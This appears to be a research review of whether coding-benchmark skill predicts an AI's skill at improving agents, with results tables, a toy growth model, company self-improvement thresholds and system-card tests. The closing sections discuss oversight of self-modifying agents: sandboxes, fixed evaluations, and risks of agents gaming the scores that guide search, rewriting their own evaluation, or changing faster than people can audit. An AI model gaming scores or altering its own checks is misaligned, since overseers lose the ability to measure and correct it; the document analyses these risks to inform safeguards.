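| Improver | First version, practice questions | Best version, practice questions | Final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.641 | 0.924 | 0.875 |
| Opus 4.7, extra-high effort | 0.668 | 0.888 | 0.856 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.545 | 0.845 | 0.813 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.521 | 0.856 | 0.810 |
| Opus 4.7, high effort | 0.615 | 0.842 | 0.807 |
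| Opus 4.7, medium effort | 0.590 | 0.794 | 0.793 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.374 | 0.712 | 0.713 |
| Opus 4.7, low effort | 0.611 | 0.690 | 0.711 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.552 | 0.711 | 0.681 |
| Codex-5.3 | 0.573 | 0.693 | 0.675 |
| Grok 0.1 | 0.344 | 0.556 | 0.563 |

All eleven settings raised the score, but the best gained 39 points and the worst only 7.5. Chance cannot easily explain this range, because each setting had three or six runs, and repeated runs with the same model and coding environment had an average standard deviation of 3.6 points.

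Codex-5.3, OpenAI's specialised coding model, came second from last. Its scaffolds did about as well as those that GPT-5.4-mini built for itself. Programming doesn't seem to have been the problem, since Codex scored 0.983 on BigToM, the benchmark whose answers are easiest to reduce to rules, slightly better than Opus at its highest effort. It scored far below Opus on the two benchmarks that required working out people's goals from their actions (0.563 compared with 0.788) or from several people's behaviour (0.528 compared with 0.876).

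The practice scores suggest that Codex fell behind Gemini 3.5 Flash when revising its scaffold. Codex's first scaffold scored higher than Gemini's, and both models tested their work about four times, but Codex gained only 12 points from its revisions while Gemini gained 30. Across all runs, the number of tests correlated only weakly with the final score (0.17), and what an improver learned from its failures mattered more.

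This is evidence against using specialised coding skill to measure skill at improving agents, although it comes from one coding model and from tasks outside programming. The study tests the broader link between solving and improving less directly than Lin and colleagues do, because it compares few of the improvers as solvers on the same questions. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.761 without a scaffold and GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.488, and Gemini was also the better improver of the two.

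### Why the two studies disagree

The results probably differ partly because the improvers were allowed to change different things. Lin and colleagues let them edit only skills on SWE-bench Verified and SkillsBench, and also prompts and memory on MCP-Atlas. The improvers could not change the tools or how the program called the model. Qian and colleagues let them write any code, and many of the scaffolds were about 1,000 lines long.

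With that freedom, an improver can put its own solution to the task into the program. One Opus scaffold answered every question in the final test with code and structured rules, and scored 0.879. In the runs that recorded how they produced each answer, accuracy rose with the share of questions that code and rules handled (correlation 0.72), while the amount of code mattered much less.

The size of the gains therefore partly reflects how well the improvers solved these puzzles themselves. An improver that works out the rules can write a program that relies little on the solver, much like the ALFWorld scaffold that reached a perfect score without calling a model. The final questions were new, but they came from the same four benchmarks and often followed the same patterns. Skill at working out these rules may be of little use for making an agent better at unfamiliar software repairs.

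The improvers in the two studies also had different opportunities to test their work. Qian and colleagues let them check a scaffold on the same practice questions and revise it, about five times on average. In the other study, each update went straight into use on the next batch, so the improver had less opportunity to compare versions and correct a mistaken diagnosis, the step where Codex and Gemini differed.

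The tasks probably matter too. An agent can answer many BigToM questions with a single rule, whereas each SWE-bench task contains a different bug. Improvers may therefore differ more when the tasks share a structure they can discover than when only general advice carries over from one task to another.

How much the gains vary between improvers also depends on the solver's room for improvement. When Qian and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the solver, the same five improvers produced gains of 2 to 16 points, compared with 8 to 37 for GPT-5.4-mini. In nine of 20 cases, a scaffold lowered Gemini's score on a benchmark.

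Nobody has yet changed these conditions one at a time. A good test would let the seven improvers from Lin and colleagues' study write any code and try several versions on practice tasks before submitting one. If their results then varied more, the restrictions in the original experiment would explain its narrow range.

Neither study closely matches the DGM. The DGM's agents can edit their whole program, as in the work by Qian and colleagues, but their task is to repair software. They also don't choose which changes to make or test new versions on the benchmark.

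### The same model with more reasoning

Both studies compare different models, while a self-improving agent keeps its model and changes its scaffold. A stronger model may have different knowledge, training and habits, which a new scaffold cannot copy. A link between solving tasks and improving agents across models would therefore not prove that a better scaffold makes the same model better at improving agents. Even without such a link, a scaffold might help by adding something the improver needs, such as a better record of past changes.

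The experiment with Opus 4.7 is a closer test, because only the model's reasoning effort changed. The average final score rose from 0.711 at low effort to 0.793, 0.807 and 0.856 at the three higher levels. In both coding environments that Qian and colleagues tried, the score rose with each increase in effort. At extra-high effort, Opus also wrote longer programs with more rules for particular kinds of question.

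So the same model can be a much better or worse improver at different effort levels. A scaffold could plausibly produce part of this effect by making the model think longer before it settles on a change. But in this experiment the researchers set the effort level, and the better results used more computation. The experiment also didn't measure whether more effort made Opus a better coder, so it doesn't show that coding skill affects how well a model improves agents.

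### Choosing an idea before testing it

An improver that cannot test every idea has to judge which ones are worth trying. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *SoundnessBench* that existing benchmarks rarely measure whether a model can do this before running an experiment. Studies of research judgement offer some indirect evidence. They concern research proposals rather than changes to a scaffold, but judging either one requires predicting what will work.

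*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether a model, given two AI safety research proposals, can pick the one that experienced researchers preferred. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and the researchers scored them from one to five, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark uses 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers felt strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points.

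The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree on 77%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near the 50% expected by chance, although both were among the best models at practical agent tasks. Almost all the models tested were within two standard deviations of chance.

The test is too small to rank the models reliably, since each score has a margin of error of about ten points. Its answers are also expert preferences, and a proposal that experts like may still fail when tried. A commenter on the forum post about *TASTE* objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal and that the models used little reasoning and could not search the web. Even so, these results show no sign that models that do well on agent benchmarks also have good research judgement.

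*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 proposals, written by AI agents that saw a field's literature up to 2025, with papers that researchers published in 2026. The agents were better at finding the directions that researchers went on to pursue than at turning them into concrete approaches. Expert reviewers saw the largest gap in how likely the ideas were to succeed, and the smallest in presentation. Self-modification may have the same weak point. It is easy to propose that an agent check its work more carefully, but much harder to design a check that catches real mistakes without rejecting good answers.

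Epoch AI's tests on its own work cover more of the research process. The tasks include graphic design and planning research projects, and staff grade the results by the standard they expect of each other. In the October round, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported a top average of 65%, shared by Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results.

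An improver needs less of this judgement when it can measure its results. In the experiments by Qian and colleagues, accuracy on the practice questions rose by an average of 22 points between an improver's first version and its best. The best practice score had a correlation of 0.96 with the final score across runs. The most successful run raised GPT-5.4-mini's final score to 0.912.

This is compatible with the poor results on TASTE, because these improvers could find a good scaffold without recognising it in advance. A search for better coding agents can likewise find changes that raise the benchmark score without recognising them in advance, but that score does not show which changes make an agent a better improver.

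## What follows if the two skills come apart

If solving tasks and improving agents are separate skills, a benchmark score poorly predicts how fast a self-rewriting agent will improve. A small growth model, in which all the numbers are invented, shows how much the rate of improvement depends on the link between the two skills.

Suppose an agent gains d points in one round. The coupling, κ (kappa), is the proportion by which that progress changes the next round's gain:

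next round's gain = d × (1 + κ).

If the first round adds 2 points and κ is 0, every later round also adds 2 points, for a total of 20 after ten rounds. The total is 31.9 points if κ is 0.1 and 13.0 if κ is −0.1. A negative κ means that progress on the benchmark makes the agent worse at improving itself.

The model so far has no limit on the supply of useful changes. In practice, the agent makes the easy fixes first. Suppose this reduces the gain by 15% a round, so that each round's gain is 0.85 × (1 + κ) times the one before.

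| Coupling κ | Ten rounds, endless fixes | Ten rounds, fixes running out | Gain in the tenth round, fixes running out |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 13.0 | 7.9 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 20.0 | 10.7 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 31.9 | 15.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.2 | 51.9 | 21.9 | 2.4 |

With a coupling of κ = 0.1, the agent gets further than with no coupling, but its successive gains shrink in both cases. They grow only if κ is above about 0.18. Compounding by this route therefore requires coupling, but weak coupling is not enough. Tan and colleagues saw gains shrink in MetaRSI both with and without revisions to the improver.

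A weak coupling can still more than double the total, even though neither agent ever speeds up. If the rounds never stopped, the total would approach 13.3 points with κ = 0 and 30.8 points with κ = 0.1.

In the model, a rising score is also not enough to identify the coupling, because an agent with κ = 0.1 whose fixes run out at 15% a round has exactly the same score curve as an agent with no coupling whose fixes run out at 6.5% a round. To tell them apart, researchers need to measure how fast the fixes run out in a second run with a frozen improver. Early scores don't help either. If fixes never run out, three rounds add 6.0 points at κ = 0 and 6.6 at κ = 0.1, a difference smaller than one task on a 60-task benchmark.

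### When scores mislead

If coding scores rise while self-modification skill stalls, anyone who assumes the two are strongly coupled will expect an acceleration that doesn't happen. In the table, an observer who assumed κ = 0.2 would predict a gain of 21.9 points over ten rounds, while an agent with no coupling would gain 10.7. Anyone judging by benchmark progress would overestimate how close the agent is to speeding up its own development.

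If better coding doesn't make an agent better at improving itself, the agent would still be a better programmer, which could be useful or dangerous. It could also speed up AI research that people direct, because they can choose the changes and judge the results even if the agent cannot. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that its AI agents now do three days of work for every day of work its human researchers do. That figure measures how much work the agents do, not how much faster research goes or whether the agents are good at improving themselves.

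An agent can also get better at improving itself without getting better at coding, which is harder to notice. It might spend ten rounds building a memory of past changes, a record of scores and a better procedure for diagnosing failures, none of which helps it fix bugs. If each round made the next improvement 10% more effective, the agent's benchmark score would stay flat while the gain it could produce in a round rose from 2 points to 5.2. The hyperagents that the researchers moved to mathematics grading also scored zero there at first, although they had much better improvers than the original.

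The DGM and SICA are unlikely to go far in this direction because both select parents by score. A system that selects improvers by what they produce is more likely to. A benchmark near its ceiling also hides changes in the improver, since its score stays flat.

Some systems, such as MetaRSI, MetaSkill-Evolve and Skill∞, revise the improver directly. In the growth model, the amount by which each revision raises the next gain then replaces the coupling κ. That amount could be large even if solving more coding tasks didn't make the improver better. Coding scores would still reflect some of the results, but growth would no longer depend on them.

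Direct work on the improver is still uncommon. Tan and colleagues surveyed 45 recent self-improving systems and found that 69% aim at a target that a machine can check, such as a test suite or an answer key. The procedure that makes the improvements is almost always a fixed program. In a wider count of 55 improvement loops across 22 fields, 53 were in fields where results can be checked by automatic tests, simulations or reproducing a published finding. Eight fields had no loop. If this pattern holds, work on improving the improver directly will probably spread first in programming and mathematics, where a system can easily check the agents that an improver produces.

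### What developers watch for

AI companies have a practical reason to care which of these cases they are in. Several have published frameworks that list dangerous capabilities, including self-improvement, and the precautions each one requires. These frameworks cover AI research as a whole, including the training of new models, so experiments on scaffolds are relevant to only part of what the companies are trying to detect.

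OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels for self-improvement, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one for automated AI research:

| Threshold | What would meet it | What the company plans to do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Meet its High standard for security |
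| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research-scientist agent, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Anthropic, automated AI research | Models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation | Strengthen security, monitor all critical development work, assess the model's alignment and publish externally reviewed risk reports |

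OpenAI's thresholds may soon change. Constantin (2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 version.

Anthropic defines a doubling as two years of normal progress in one year, where "normal" is the pace of the fastest extended period of progress without much help from AI. For example, if better algorithms and more computing power together normally make training nine times as effective in a year, a doubled pace would make it 81 times as effective. This is different from doubling what each researcher gets done, because twice the input does not necessarily bring twice the progress, according to the policy. Anthropic (2026) says in its log of policy changes that it rewrote the definition in April because readers could have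 taken it to mean either doubled progress or doubled researcher output.

Most of these thresholds describe AI's effect on the speed of research, and none is a benchmark score. The speed of research depends on every skill involved, so these thresholds don't assume that an AI that codes well is also good at improving itself. But a company can observe such an effect only once it has begun. OpenAI has two criteria for its Critical level. It calls one, faster model generations, a "lagging indicator" and the other, a superhuman research scientist, a leading one. To anticipate acceleration, a company needs tests it can run beforehand, so it again matters which skills those tests measure.

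Anthropic does not commit to particular tests. It says in its policy that AI is developing too fast to specify in much detail in advance which evaluations it will use to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for AI research, which was then defined slightly differently. It added that ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like".

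### Five tests, all done in code

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, describes five tests of self-improvement.

| Test | What the AI does | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Research debugging | Finds and resolves 41 real problems from OpenAI's research experiments | Share solved |
| KernelGen 1P | Writes and tunes kernels, small programs that do heavy calculations on a chip, for OpenAI's own hardware | Correctness, and speed compared with a baseline |
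| NanoGPT | Speeds up the training of a small language model on one graphics chip | Share of the training time saved |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Trains a small open model to do better on a benchmark, within five hours | How far it closes the gap between the untrained base model and a reference model |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Builds machine-learning models for 72 competition problems | Rank among a set of strong solutions |

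Astra solved 32 of the 41 research debugging problems (78.05%), each of which had originally taken experienced researchers hours to days. OpenAI reports that this result is below its indicative threshold for the High level. OpenAI chose debugging as a possible early sign of research ability because it involves searching through a lot of information but doesn't require new infrastructure.

All five are coding tasks because the AI works by reading, writing and running programs. But they test more of the steps involved in self-modification than SWE-bench does, such as reading evidence, choosing a change and judging the result. A SWE-bench task includes a description of the fault, whereas in six of the debugging problems the AI has to rediscover misbehaving models or faulty training environments without being told what to look for. In PostTrainBench Lite, the AI has to choose the training data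 and the method, run its own evaluations and decide what to try next.

Three of the tests also measure an improvement to something else. The NanoGPT score is

(baseline training time − new training time) / baseline training time,

with negative results counted as zero. The best human solution scores 72.38%. PostTrainBench Lite uses

(score of the trained model − score of the base model) / (score of the reference model − score of the base model),

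limited to the range from 0 to 1. Both resemble imp@k, the measure from *Hyperagents*, because the AI gets credit for what its changes do to another system. KernelGen 1P likewise compares a new kernel with a baseline.

These tests measure only one step of improvement in a narrow setting. The small model produced in PostTrainBench Lite is not used to train anything, and a faster training program is not used to design the next one. OpenAI itself cautions that NanoGPT does not show that a model could design and run training at the largest scale. PostTrainBench Lite also caps its scores, so an AI that matches the reference model gets the same score as one that far exceeds it.

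OpenAI has already had to replace some earlier tests. Models were approaching the maximum score on Monorepo-Bench, and OPQA included problems that no model could solve under the test conditions. When models are near a test's maximum score, their scores can stay almost flat even as they improve, so the test may not show whether progress is accelerating.

Self-improvement gets fewer independent checks than other risks. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique on an AI safety forum, points out that self-improvement was the only tracked risk without an outside evaluator in the GPT-5.5 system card. It argues that independent bodies should decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, because the companies profit from continuing. For Astra, outside groups SecureBio and Irregular tested biology and cybersecurity, but the self-improvement section of its system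 card reports only OpenAI's own tests. Outside evaluators would make the results more trustworthy, but they too would have to decide what to measure.

### What a separate test of the improver would add

A developer could compare how well its own models improve an agent from the same starting point, as in the MetaRSI experiment. OpenAI could have GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each make 50 attempts at improving one fixed coding agent, then score the results on tasks that neither model had seen. If Astra's agents were no better than Sol's, Astra's higher debugging score would be weak evidence that it brings self-acceleration closer. If Astra's agents were much better but the two models scored alike on every other test, the developer would have a warning that the other tests had not provided.

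Researchers could use the same set-up to test for compounding by comparing Astra as an improver before and after it revised its own instructions and tools. If the old version added 10 points and the new one added 11, one round of self-revision would have made the improver 10% more effective. They could then compare that gain with how quickly useful changes were running out. Repeating the test after each revision would show whether the advantage grows or fades.

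The result of such a test depends on how much room the starting agent leaves for improvement, so researchers would need several starting agents of different strengths. Testing only scaffold changes would also miss an AI that is mainly good at training new models.

They also require far more task attempts. In the transplant experiment in *Hyperagents*, each promising new solver attempted 100 grading tasks. One measurement of imp@50 could therefore take up to 5,000 attempts before the final test, compared with 100 for an ordinary score on the same tasks. Five repeats could take 25,000.

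### The case for keeping the coding tests

Coding tests are still worth using, partly because they are cheap. They run automatically, so a developer can repeat them on every new model and compare the results over time. They also measure a skill that self-modification requires. Zhang and colleagues make a similar point about AI development in general when they call benchmark gains "necessary but insufficient indicators".

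This is a good argument for running the tests, but an improver may need only basic coding skill. In the experiments by Lin and colleagues, Qwen3-32B was a very weak solver but about as good an improver as Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified. A low coding score is therefore weaker evidence against a model being a good improver than it seems, at least where the model can help without writing much code. The strongest models passed the basic level long ago, so their coding scores can't rule out that they are good improvers.

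A developer could run coding tests on every model and save the expensive improver tests for when coding scores are least informative, such as when they reach their ceiling or when a system starts to revise its own improvement procedure. An improver test would also be useful after a sudden jump in coding scores, because it could show whether the system has become better at improving itself too.

### What the researchers keep fixed

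The DGM and hyperagents papers also discuss oversight. Zhang and colleagues warn that selecting only for benchmark scores could introduce security flaws or unwanted behaviour along with the gains. If the benchmark does not measure safety, the loop could amplify these problems over generations. The agents' code could also become too complicated for people to follow.

In the DGM experiments, every agent ran in a sandbox that isolated it from the rest of the computer, and each run had a strict time limit. The agents could change only their own Python code. The researchers monitored the changes, kept a record of every agent's ancestry and did not use the evolved agents in real software projects. They found no sign of harmful behaviour.

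They also see a possible benefit, since a search could select for safety or transparency if the evaluation measured them. It would be difficult to make the agents keep these properties while they rewrite themselves. One of their ideas is a part of the system that the agents cannot modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest.

*Hyperagents* describes similar precautions for agents that can rewrite more of themselves. The agents had no general internet access, and the researchers published logs of the agents' prompts, actions, code changes and failures. They also kept the test tasks hidden from the agents. The paper acknowledges that this stops agents from learning the test answers but not from gaming the scores that guide the search. The larger risk, according to the paper, is that self-modifying systems may eventually change faster than people can audit them, and that today's safeguards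 may become "strained or infeasible" as the systems grow more capable.

In both projects' main experiments, the agents could not change the rules for choosing parents and evaluating agents. *Hyperagents* says that keeping these rules fixed helps with stability and safety, but also counts it as a limitation, because a fully self-improving system would be able to change them too. It describes making selection and evaluation editable as a promising next step, and the DGM paper also leaves an editable search process to future work. *Hyperagents* also states that its results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

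That coding skill and self-improvement skill may diverge is a reason to be careful about letting agents change their own evaluation or archive. A fixed evaluation that records only task scores can miss an agent that is better at self-improvement, but it gives every generation the same test. If agents could rewrite the evaluation, a rising score might mean only that the test had become easier, and researchers could no longer use scores to compare earlier and later agents. A fixed archive also keeps old agents in working order, so researchers can later test early and late improvers side by side.

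People could also keep control of particular steps. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September 2026, lists among the company's aims an automated AI researcher and ways for people to "remain part of the self-improvement loop". If people only review finished code, they check the step that coding benchmarks already cover best. They could oversee the part of the loop that compounding depends on by approving each change to the improvement procedure, with a measurement of how the last change affected the improver.
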